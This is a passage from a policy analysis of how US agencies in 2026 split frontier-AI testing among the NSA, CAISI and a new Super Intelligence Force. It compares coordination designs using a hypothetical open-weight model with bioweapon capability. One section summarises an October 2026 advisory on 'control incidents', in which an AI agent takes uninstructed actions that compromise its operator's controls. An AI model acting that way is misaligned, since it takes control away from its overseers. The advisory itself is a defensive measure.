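In the new memorandum, the White House instead gave the Defense Department, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director review these methods before any are published. The Defense and Energy Departments, the NSA and the intelligence director also had to form partnerships with willing companies, in which they might share threat intelligence, red-team models together or help to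 vet staff.

In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that Biden had sent frontier-model testing through a civilian standards body, whereas Trump was bringing it in-house and making it a condition of contracts. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, saw more continuity than change in policy for the national security agencies.

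Both can be right, because the memorandum deals mainly with AI that the government itself uses. Its tests cover what a buyer needs to know, such as whether a system works reliably and whether a commander can stop it. Biden's memorandum also required agencies to find out what a hostile member of the public could do with a commercial model. Trump's order covers that question for hacking. Neither of his public documents assigns it to anyone for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, though Memorandum 11 has a classified annex that might.

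### The halt to CAISI's reports

The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. Officials had also told it to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The newspaper's sources were anonymous. CAISI continued testing models internally.

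The sources described a struggle for control. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted security to count for more in model evaluation, and the order was a victory for them. Other officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order created a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman said the entire administration was working closely together. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried instead that overzealous testing could slow companies down, whichever agency ran it.

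CAISI published again after the reported halt. NIST's page about the centre includes its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai did not release until 16 June. The assessment's title still uses the name CAISI, so it probably came out before the centre was renamed in October.

Yet in November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why. Officials may have objected mainly to reports on American models, which would explain the discrepancy. A report on a Chinese competitor's weaknesses reveals no American company's secrets and may even help American companies sell their own models.

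The centre issued two more documents that autumn. On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing advice on AI incidents. On 24 November it was publishing methods again, asking in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they could do without it. But neither these documents nor the GLM-5.2 assessment reports how a new American closed model performed.

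### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies' voluntary framework was due on 1 August. The White House finalised it that month but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in late August that the NSA had a key role in the new testing programme. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

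The order's 30 days of early access apply only to covered frontier models, so access to "all" models would go further. The NSA has a practical reason to want broader access, since it can't tell which models pass the threshold without examining some that don't.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because attackers could learn from it which abilities worry the government, and developers could train their models on the questions. But the framework presumably explains how a company submits a model, who may see it and what happens to the results, and an attacker would gain little from knowing that. Theo Bearman, a researcher at IAPS, wanted the framework to set clear expectations for how developers act on the findings before they pass a model on, but outsiders can't check whether it does without seeing the text.

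### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. In the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), he said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies. Under its charter, as reported by Hindustan Times, Clayton is the chair, and his vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government.

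Besides hacking, the charter covers biosecurity and risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply. The group will also consider civil liberties, the possible harm from too much regulation, and whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. It has 120 days to report to Trump. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) dates the start of its work to mid-October, so the report would be due around mid-February 2027. Trump has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

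The Force is the closest the government has had to a single lead since June. Its chair comes from the intelligence agencies, and none of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department. But the FTC's chairman brings a civilian mission that the June order left out. Democrats in Congress doubted that the Force would achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

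On 3 December, members of the Force met six developers that had signed a voluntary accord on controlling their own models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. Board committees are to review compliance by 31 January 2027.

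CAISI has moved closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent head, and NIST's director was filling in. The new arrangement might bring it more money and prominence, but critics worried that politics might affect its findings, or that it might soften them to please the industry.

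### The cryptography statement of December 2026

The joint response to a discovery in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private, shows how security agencies can lead. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that AI companies had told the government about new findings that affect the security of some encryption in use today. They said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

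According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA urged those who run or supply the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption, which should withstand both ordinary computers and future quantum computers. The NSA also told operators to find and remove several older encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use.

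The Paypers noted that the joint statement did not identify the affected systems or give technical details. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new methods quickly.

The two messages are consistent. Spies can collect encrypted military data now and decrypt it years later, so the owners of such data have reason to hurry even if nobody can read it today. But a bank's security chief who saw "no immediate threat" beside "immediately accelerate" could not tell how urgent the problem was for the bank, because the agencies had withheld the facts needed to judge this.

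OpenAI and Anthropic then supplied some of those facts in their own statement. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They kept their methods secret and planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

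Coordination succeeded here in some respects. The developers came forward, the agencies assessed the findings with them and agreed on a public position, and the Force repeated it at its meeting the next day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies publicly backed the call to upgrade, according to the Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). But NIST was not one of the three agencies behind the statement, even though everyone is supposed to adopt its standards. A civilian standards body could have told businesses which standards remained safe without revealing how to attack the others.

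### The case for a security agency

Designing a good cyber benchmark requires knowledge of real attacks. The NSA knows which methods foreign hackers use and which defences stop them, and much of that knowledge is secret. When CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it used 40 public hacking challenges. A model that solves those may still fail against a well-defended network, and the NSA is better placed than CAISI to judge whether it would.

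But the NSA can contribute this knowledge without being in charge. Anthropic built its nuclear classifier using NNSA's judgement, and the NSA also belongs to CAISI's TRAINS Taskforce. However, this approach depends on agencies being willing to lend their experts. An agency with urgent work of its own may send its best people elsewhere, especially if another agency will get the credit.

Security agencies also have secure facilities, which matter when testers handle unreleased models without safeguards or find unfixed flaws. But the Energy Department has secure laboratories too, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow for classified testing, so the need for secure facilities doesn't justify giving one agency control over every kind of test. The Congressional Research Service also warned that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers.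 Keeping fewer copies of those details would reduce that danger whichever agency leads.

A security agency's authority is harder to replace. CAISI is a small office with voluntary agreements, while Memorandum 11 directs the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. The administration has also gone beyond voluntary testing at least once, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company will probably take a warning more seriously from officials who can end its contracts or require it to suspend a model.

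The June order gives the NSA no such power over developers, because its framework is voluntary. Power over developers can also make them less open. The Defense Department buys AI models, and it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over how the department could use the company's models. A developer in that position might fear that officials would use a bad test result as leverage in the next contract negotiation.

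The NSA has another conflict of interest. It spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it may benefit when a software flaw stays secret, while everyone who uses the software benefits from a fix. The Treasury-led clearinghouse is a partial safeguard because its purpose includes distributing fixes, but it can only help with flaws it knows about.

### The case for a civilian agency

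Developers have cooperated with CAISI since 2024, and OpenAI publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. The Wall Street Journal reported that analysts thought the June order might complicate release plans if companies feared that security officials would judge a model risky and delay it. Those companies may offer less access or show a model later, when changes are harder to make.

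Companies' preference for CAISI is weak evidence of its quality, though, because any company would rather have a tester that can't delay its products. The cryptography case also suggests that developers will share sensitive findings with security agencies when they see a common danger. The developers in that case had a strong interest in sharing because the weak encryption protected their own systems too, and they might be less willing to share a flaw that could only embarrass them.

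Civilian agencies have a clearer advantage in publishing methods. When NIST puts a draft on uplift out for comment, a biologist can point out that a task is too easy or that a control group is missing. Developers can run the same kind of test themselves, and other governments can compare results. Testers can publish the method and keep the questions private, as Scale did with DualChem, which addresses the usual objection that published tests soon become useless because models learn the answers. The NSA could also publish methods, which the White House's Memorandum 11 allows "where appropriate", but intelligence agencies have less reason to publish and less practice doing it.

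Outside scrutiny matters most when a finding is wrong or someone wants to bury it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), opposed accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that a national security approach could overshadow consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Bearman found no role for independent evaluators in the order's benchmarking process, and doubted that government testers alone could keep up with the number of new models.

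CAISI's record is the best evidence against this argument. Officials reportedly silenced it, and its director lost his job after four days, even though it was a civilian office in the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that CAISI's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not guarantee that the public would see results. A civilian body without a legal basis or a duty to publish is therefore little more independent than an office in the White House. Congress could give it both, and could also require the NSA to publish unclassified summaries.

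Civilian leadership helps most outside cybersecurity. Hacking specialists have no particular expertise in biology or toxic chemicals, and the order's threshold doesn't cover either. Bearman wanted it to include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, as well as models' ability to speed up AI research. A defender of the order could answer that hacking was the most urgent danger and that the threshold can expand later. If it does, the NSA director would have to decide whether a model can provide dangerous information about biological viruses, and would need NIH or the Energy Department to make that assessment.

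The NSA has a good claim to lead classified tests of models' hacking abilities, but a much weaker claim to lead in every field. CAISI is better suited to developing public methods and bringing in other expertise. It would be a more convincing leader if the White House could not easily stop its reports.

### What falls between the halves

CAISSI's current mandate to lead unclassified evaluations of commercial models allows civilian and security agencies to divide the work. The NSA and its partners run the classified cyber benchmark, but some important work falls outside both roles.

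A new model that is mediocre at hacking but unusually good at planning experiments with pathogens would not reach the cyber threshold, so the order's early access would not apply. CAISSI could still test the model under its own agreement with the developer. But whether the model's answers would help someone make a real weapon may be a classified question, and no public presidential document now names an agency to answer it. The gap is partly old, because in 2024 Biden only told three agencies to plan classified chemical and biological tests together.

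A split can also produce misleading reports. CAISSI might find on its unclassified tests that a model hacks no better than its predecessor, while the NSA's secret benchmark shows a large improvement. Publishing CAISSI's result would falsely reassure readers, but withholding it might lead them to guess that the classified tests had found a improvement. CAISSI could avoid the problem by publishing all its unclassified results on a fixed schedule, with a standing warning that classified tests may show something different.

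Joe O'Brien of IAPS expected that companies might keep their most capable models only for internal use, partly to speed up their own research. The order's 30-day period ends on the date the developer plans to give a covered model to other partners, and a model kept for internal use has no such date. O'Brien still wanted the NSA to include these models in its benchmarking.

The incident advice of 16 October was a step towards closing this gap. CAISSI, the NSA and CISA aimed it at organisations that train and test highly capable AI agents, including agents the public can't use. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explained the advice's central term, the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident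 originates in the AI system itself. The agencies exclude cases where an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, because they count those actions as instructed.

The three agencies recommended ten voluntary practices, such as restricting an agent's network access, preparing to shut it down and preserving evidence. Their recommendations are better evidence of civilian and security agencies working together than the cryptography statement is, because NIST took part and people in its industry consortium gave feedback.

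A company whose AI agent breaks into someone else's network may end up reporting to several offices. CISA receives any cyber incident reports that the law requires, and the agencies want companies to voluntarily send details about the AI to both CAISSI and the NSA's AI security centre, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a Justice Department task force that coordinates the department's investigations involving AI and is its main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. A company's lawyers may hesitate to volunteer details if they don't know whether prosecutors will see them.

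The outside auditors that companies are hiring under the accord add to the confusion. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what role was left for government testing if companies also set up their own evaluations. Government testers could check the auditors' work on questions that need secret knowledge, but someone would have to decide which questions those are and make sure the results reach both CAISSI and the NSA. Trump could solve part of this problem without deciding which agency should lead, by reviving Biden's rule that agencies send CAISI their results within 30 days.

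## Which form of coordination works best?

Governments can apply several agencies' knowledge to an AI model in at least four ways. They can move the experts into one agency, set up a central hub that deals with developers and borrows experts from sector agencies, name a lead agency for each kind of risk, or seat the agencies on a council as equals. These designs differ in who controls the money, the staff, the final decision and access to the models.

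| Design | Access to models | Money and staff | Final word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agency | The agency | Its own | The head of the agency |
| Central hub | The hub, which can share it | The hub pays for common tools, and sector agencies lend experts | The hub on test results, usually its superiors on policy |
| Lead agency for each risk | Each lead, in its own field | Each lead's own, with help from partners | Each lead, in its own field |
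| Council of equals | Whichever members have it | Each member's own | The members together |

Governments mix these designs. The American arrangements of late 2026 include a hub (CAISI), a lead agency for hacking (the NSA) and a body that resembles a council (the Super Intelligence Force). The AI institutions are too new to show which design works best, so most of the evidence comes from older fields such as food safety and border control.

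### The costs and benefits of sharing a field

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, examined what happens when Congress gives several agencies the same job or different parts of a larger one. This is normal in American government. According to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, the average law delegates power to almost three executive agencies, and most joint policymaking is voluntary.

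One of Freeman and Rossi's examples is food safety, which involves fifteen federal agencies. The Food and Drug Administration sets standards for most foods, the Department of Agriculture sets them for meat and poultry, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits pesticide residues. GAO concluded in 2008 that this division led to inconsistent oversight and wasted resources, which added to the risk of unsafe food.

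Agencies that share a field spend time on disputes over jurisdiction and may do the same work twice, while companies face conflicting demands. The agencies may also pursue conflicting aims or act with only part of the information, and in the worst case each waits for another to act. But Freeman and Rossi also found that agencies can compete usefully, contribute different expertise and make up for one another's failures. The two law professors listed the effort of monitoring the agencies as both a drawback and a possible benefit, presumably because overseers have more agencies to watch but can also learn from one about another's mistakes.

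Laws that make one agency consult another differ in how much influence they give the agency consulted. Freeman and Rossi arranged them from weakest to strongest:

- **Permission to consult.** The EPA may ask other agencies about an application to register a pesticide.
- **A duty to consult.** Agencies planning major projects must ask the wildlife agencies whether they would endanger protected species. The courts take the answer so seriously that it can work like a veto.
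- **A duty to reply in public.** When the EPA writes pesticide rules, it must publish any comments that the agriculture and health departments send within 30 days, along with its response.
- **A duty to follow the advice by default.** The federal energy regulator can reject other agencies' recommendations on a hydropower licence only if it publishes findings that they conflict with its legal duties.
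- **A need for consent.** The Interior Department cannot issue rules on coal mining waste until the EPA agrees.

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director must consult other officials before deciding which models are covered, but does not have to follow their advice or respond to it publicly. If the threshold ever extends to biology, a stronger rule would make sense, such as requiring the director to accept the health agencies' judgement about a virus unless he records his reasons for rejecting it, in a classified file if necessary. That would give the people who understand the subject more influence over the decision without giving every agency a veto.

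The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on how agencies should work, based a formal recommendation on Freeman and Rossi's study. The recommendation covers joint rules, agreements between agencies and consultation. But in a reply to the study, Biber (2012) pointed out that governments will always have to decide how far to group different issues together, whichever coordination tool they use.

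### One agency that absorbs the expertise

A single agency is the simplest design to understand. In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) supported something close to it, a Federal AI and Robotics Commission, building on an idea from the legal scholar Ryan Calo. They gave the example of Toyota cars that reportedly accelerated by themselves, where the Department of Transportation had to bring in NASA to help investigate the control systems.

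Brundage and Bryson thought the government had too few AI experts and that those it had were too scattered. A new agency could help with both problems, especially if Congress let it hire quickly and pay competitive salaries, as it had done for the energy research agency ARPA-E. But they wanted only partial centralisation, because many agencies have to deal with AI in their own fields and couldn't do so if all the experts moved to one place.

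Freeman and Rossi were more doubtful about mergers. Congress rarely agrees to them, because committees, officials and interest groups defend the existing agencies, and the president cannot carry out a large reorganisation alone. A merger also may not solve the problem. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress combined activities from more than 40 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Disputes over who handled drug trafficking and immigration continued, and GAO later warned that drug investigators might duplicate each other's work and endanger officers.

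For frontier AI, some expertise would also lose its value if it moved into a single agency. A virologist who leaves a laboratory to test chatbots full time will gradually fall behind in virology. The government would not move NNSA's weapons programme and its nuclear scientists into an AI agency either. A single agency could still employ enough biologists, chemists and hackers to recognise a problem, but it would have to rely on outside experts for the hardest judgements, so it would work partly as a hub.

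### A hub with sector agencies around it

A hub gives developers one place to go and leaves most experts where they are. A comparison of CAISI with its British counterpart, UK AISI, suggests that how well a hub works depends heavily on its budget. CAISI had $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's funding, which would be near $80 million.

UK AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its large budget lets it employ many of its own researchers and borrow only the rarer skills. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the staff would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which has laboratories for chemical and biological defence, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. It also announced a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. The institute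 is not a regulator, so it relies on developers' agreement to test closed models. Ministers decide how to respond to the results.

CAISI can afford far fewer specialists of its own, so it depends on the agencies in its TRAINS Taskforce. Freeman and Rossi recommended that governments fund consultation between agencies, make their written agreements easier to find and track the total resources used for joint work. The public cannot see TRAINS's consultation funding, written agreements or total resources. If another department lends CAISI a toxicologist, it is not clear who pays her salary or who can recall her.

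Agencies can strengthen a hub for less than the cost of giving it its own experts in every field. GAO notes that agencies sometimes put staff from several bodies in one building. For example, a biologist who spent two days a week at the hub and three in her own laboratory would keep her skills current and already know the testers when an urgent case arrived.

### Outside assessors

Under the 2026 executive order, the NSA helps to set the classified cyber benchmark and its director decides which models pass the threshold. In a policy memo carried in its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposed that federally funded research and development centres do the testing between those two steps. These centres are non-profit or university-run institutions that work mainly for a government sponsor. The memo names four,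 including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

The process would begin when a developer volunteered a model. The Defense Department would assign the model to a centre, and the developer would give that centre access. Staff there would run the classified tests on isolated computers and keep full logs. They would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it did not, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA director would still make the final decision, but would have to do so with another organisation's evidence on file.

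FAS compared this with FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk. Freeman and Rossi described a similar separation in workplace safety, where one agency writes and enforces the standards and another hears the cases against employers. They thought coordination between the two was mostly undesirable because the agency that hears the cases needs to be impartial.

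FAS guessed that the scheme would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. At 15 to 30 evaluations a year, the running cost would be roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation. The scheme would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually, less than 1% of the total that Congress lets the Defense Department buy from such centres. FAS called this staffing estimate hypothetical because the department does not publish the figures needed for a better one.

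Even the lower estimate for running costs is twice CAISI's budget. FAS acknowledged that CAISI might be too small to test so many models within the order's 30 days, and used this to argue for the centres. Congress could also solve the problem by giving CAISI the money. However, the centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, which CAISI could not get quickly even with more money.

The four centres are only partly independent. Developers do not fund them, so they have little reason to please a developer. But they depend on the defence and security agencies whose benchmark they would apply, and their staff might hesitate to report that it was badly designed. GAO has also criticised the government's oversight of such centres and its use of noncompetitive contracts. FAS answered that using the centres would still be better than letting one office set the standard and judge who meets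 it. That seems right for cyber tests, but an assessor funded from outside the defence budget would be a stronger check.

### A lead agency for each risk

American infrastructure policy already uses this design, with a lead agency for each sector. In June 2024, AI policy researchers proposed a similar system for dangerous AI abilities, called "coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities". They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a software flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

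A coordinator in the government would take reports from AI companies, whistleblowers and independent researchers, sort them by type of danger, and send the important ones to the working group for that danger. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH, would lead the group on biological weapons. Homeland Security would lead on chemical weapons, NNSA on nuclear and radiological weapons, and CISA on hacking. The coordinator's own staff would handle models that act without human control, because no existing agency had a clear claim to that subject. CAISI would sit on every group to provide AI expertise.

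The researchers proposed centralising reporting because a person who stumbles on a dangerous ability may not know whom to tell. Different agencies would then respond, since each danger calls for different expertise. The researchers estimated that the coordinating office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. This budget would cover sorting the reports, but the lead agencies would have to fund testing and defence.

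Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives a reason to assign such roles in advance. He compares infrastructure protection with the international rules on disease outbreaks, which require countries to report certain events within a set time, and with the International Atomic Energy Agency's common scale for nuclear incidents. In each field, people know before a crisis who must tell whom and what the terms mean.

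He also saw why AI is harder to divide up. A cyberattack could disable the safety systems of a biological laboratory, and the experts on hacking and on pathogens would each understand only part of the problem. Dividing the work by risk therefore requires someone to notice such cases and decide who handles them. Otherwise, two leads may both act, or each may assume that the other has.

A lead agency may also have more urgent work. During an outbreak of an ordinary disease, the health department's best virologists will be busy, and a report about a chatbot may have to wait. A hub that works only on AI will not have that problem, but it may have nobody who can interpret the report.

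### A council of equals

Japan comes closest to this design among the countries compared here. Its AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the industry ministry. Many ministries and agencies help steer it, including those responsible for communications, foreign affairs, defence and the police, along with several national research institutes. Officials can use this network to compare methods and guidance across government, but the institute cannot give orders to the ministries.

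The European Union has a council too, the AI Board, with one representative from each member state, but it mostly advises. The AI Act makes the European Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office does the work. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff. The office must consult the board before it evaluates a model, but doesn't need the board's consent.

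The Commission also began recruiting 60 independent experts for a scientific panel in 2025. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a risk across the Union. The Commission can then demand access to the model, ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a provider that refuses. CAISI and UK AISI have no comparable powers. The European system combines a hub that has legal authority with outside scientists who can issue alerts and a council that must be consulted.

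Councils are good at bringing out objections. A health ministry can explain what hospitals would lose if a model became unavailable, and no other member can order it to stop objecting. Councils are weaker when their members have to agree. Freeman and Rossi described power lines across federal land, which may need approval from numerous agencies, any of which can block the project. Members can also share the credit for a success while leaving it unclear who was responsible for a failure.

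GAO found that groups with shared leadership coped by rotating the main tasks, agreeing on procedures at their first meetings and putting different members in charge of different activities. These practices suit regular work such as comparing test methods. They are less useful in an emergency, when the member whose turn it is to lead may know the least about the problem.

Congress could write a council into law so that a new president could not simply dissolve it. Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warned that coordination required by statute can blur agencies' accountability to the president and make them more independent of him, which could interfere with his role as head of the administration. That independence appeals to people who worry that officials could suppress an unwelcome test result.

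### GAO's checklist

GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) offers a way to examine any of the four designs. It lists eight practices, each with questions that agencies should be able to answer:

1. Define common outcomes, both short-term and long-term.
2. Ensure accountability by monitoring progress and rewarding people who contribute to joint work.
3. Bridge organisational cultures by building trust and agreeing on terms.
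4. Identify leaders and plan how leadership will last.
5. Clarify who does what and how the group makes decisions.
6. Include all the relevant participants, with the right skills and a range of views.
7. Find the staff, money and information systems for the work.
8. Put agreements in writing and keep them up to date.

GAO drew up an earlier version in 2012. To update it, the auditors reviewed recent academic research, interviewed nine specialists and six award-winning senior officials, and analysed 58 GAO reports for examples. One concerned radioactive materials that are used in medicine and industry but could also be used in a weapon. Several agencies were promoting safer alternatives, but GAO found that the government had no strategy for coordinating their efforts.

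The practices reflect experience across many fields, but GAO did not test how much each one contributes to success, and the list doesn't favour any particular design. It is more useful for finding the weak point of a design a government has already chosen. A single agency should have little trouble with leadership or money, but is most likely to fail by leaving out participants it needs, because it may not realise whose knowledge it lacks. A hub's weak point is usually resources, since other bodies control the experts. Lead agencies need to pay most attention to roles where their fields meet, and a council to how it makes decisions.

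The hardest question for the current American system is how its leadership will last. CAISI lacked a permanent head in late 2026. The Super Intelligence Force has a chair and a charter, but its main deadline is only a few months away and Congress has not written the force into law. The October 2026 advice on AI incidents did better on common terms, because CAISI, the NSA and CISA agreed on a definition of a control incident before they had to handle one together.

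### An open-weight model posted on a Friday

Suppose a developer posts an open-weight model on a Friday evening. On Saturday, a university virologist finds that it can correct a mistake in a procedure for growing a dangerous virus, which earlier models could not do. She doesn't know whether she has found a real danger or a lucky answer, and she has no security clearance.

Any agency can test the model, but copies are already spreading. The Llama 3 version cited by the Copyright Office had about 200,000 downloads a day. At that rate, people would download the new model nearly half a million times by Monday morning. An obscure model would spread much more slowly, so the government might still have time to ask the developer and the main hosting sites to take it down. Announcing the danger too early could backfire by telling hostile users which file to get.

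**Under a single agency**, the virologist calls a number that every researcher knows. A duty officer brings in one of the agency's cleared biologists, who downloads the model and repeats the test on the agency's computers. The agency pays for everything. By Sunday evening, the agency's head can decide whether to contact the hosts and what to tell the public. This is the fastest response, but it relies on one team. If the agency's biologist specialises in bacteria and misjudges the model's answer about a virus, nobody else can correct her.

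**Under a hub**, the report also reaches the right office quickly. The hub can load the model if it has computers ready, although the hosting service that NIST sought for CAISI in 2026 would have been allowed a few business days to get a new model running. The hub then needs a security-cleared virologist from another agency, and her manager has to release her at the weekend. The hub pays for the computers, and the other agency probably pays her salary. In Britain, UK AISI could turn to Dstl, but the two answer to different departments. The hub can tell the developer what it found, but a minister or the White House decides whether to warn the public, and officials could delay the warning for political reasons.

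**Under lead agencies**, HHS takes charge once the report arrives. In a similar example from the 2024 proposal, academics find before a biological design tool is released that it produces viable viruses more often than it used to. The coordinator alerts the biology group, and the lead checks the finding in a Defense Department laboratory and consults the disease control agency. Later the government asks the developer to give access only to people with a good reason to use the tool, and works with DNA manufacturers to improve their screening of orders.

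Given the facts on Friday, limiting access would no longer work for copies people had already downloaded. Better screening and medical defences would still help, and HHS knows more about both than an AI agency does. HHS would pay for the biological work, decide on the health response and inform the public, as it does in an outbreak. But it could not decide alone whether to ask hosting companies to remove the model, because removing it would also affect businesses and researchers outside its field.

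The proposal is unclear about which agency would lead in this case. Its list of working groups puts HHS in charge of biology, but its example names both the Defense Department and HHS. If the government adopted both versions, officials might lose time working out who should convene the call.

**Under a council**, the virologist probably contacts the agency she knows best, such as the one that funds her research, and that agency alerts the other members. Each can test the model with its own cleared staff and at its own expense, so three agencies may start the same work while a fourth waits for their results. The members must then agree on a public statement and on whether to approach the hosts. They would probably do this well by the following Friday, but by Monday they might have agreed only on a statement vague enough for every member to accept.

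A council would be more useful once the urgent work was over. If hospitals had started to use the model, someone would need to weigh its danger against what patients would lose without it. The council could hear from agencies that know about medicine, competition and research before the government advised people to stop using the model.

Much of the delay in these examples comes from decisions that officials could have made beforehand. Mengesha proposed a register of advance plans. A public authority would describe possible crises, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file a plan for each. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps, such as two agencies each expecting the other to provide the laboratory.

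Companies might resist, since a written plan limits their freedom and costs money to prepare. Mengesha suggested rewarding companies for good plans, for example with eligibility for government contracts, and making them forfeit a bond if they failed to act as promised. A plan limited to government agencies would avoid most of these objections. It could start with the Friday case and name one person to take the call, one laboratory to check the result and one official to decide.

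### Speed, depth, independence and duplication

The Friday case favours combining one office that receives reports and obtains models, a lead agency chosen in advance for each familiar danger, and an official with authority to settle disputes between them. This is close to the 2024 proposal. A single agency would be slightly faster, but it would have less depth of expertise in the cases where a wrong answer does the most harm. Even in ordinary weeks, though, the combination requires a dozen agencies to keep trained people available for emergencies that may not come.

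Testers' independence depends more on who can block publication of their results than on the form of coordination. A minister can silence a single agency, a hub or a lead agency if nobody has a duty to publish. A council is harder to silence because its members have different superiors, but they may withhold findings in order to agree. A law requiring testers to publish at least a short summary would probably protect their findings better than moving the testers to a different part of the government.

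Critics of shared authority most often object to duplication, and some of it is wasteful. Two agencies that ask a developer for the same access and study the same questions will mostly make the same mistakes. Freeman and Rossi's point about insurance applies only if the second team could catch what the first one missed, which requires different methods, questions or specialists with different training.

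A rough calculation shows how much the choice of models matters. Suppose a test costs $1 million, within the range implied by the FAS estimates, and one model in 100 has a dangerous ability. The first team misses it one time in five, and a second team with different methods catches four in five of those misses. If the second team tests every model, it will find a dangerous ability that the first team missed once in 625 tests on average (0.01 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0016), at a cost of $625 million per discovery.

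Now suppose that the second team tests only models on which the first team's result was undetermined, and that one in five of those is dangerous. It makes a discovery about once in six tests (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), so each discovery costs a little over $6 million. If it repeats the first team's questions and catches one dangerous model in ten instead of four in five, each discovery costs $50 million. The inputs are invented, but the hundredfold difference between the first two cases comes from testing models already in doubt.

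A second test is therefore worthwhile when the first result is unclear, the possible harm is severe and the second team works differently. It is most worthwhile just before a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them if testing missed a danger, and a false alarm could deprive many people of a useful model. Once the weights are public, a second test no longer takes up the developer's time, so agencies can repeat one another's work more easily, but they have fewer ways to act on what they find.

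## What has government testing found about open-weight models?

American and British government testers have found that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months, depending on the task and the method. They also found that these models' safeguards often fail to stop misuse. The leading open-weight models in their 2026 tests were all Chinese. Most of the published results come from CAISI, because the administration directed it in the AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish its findings.

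### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

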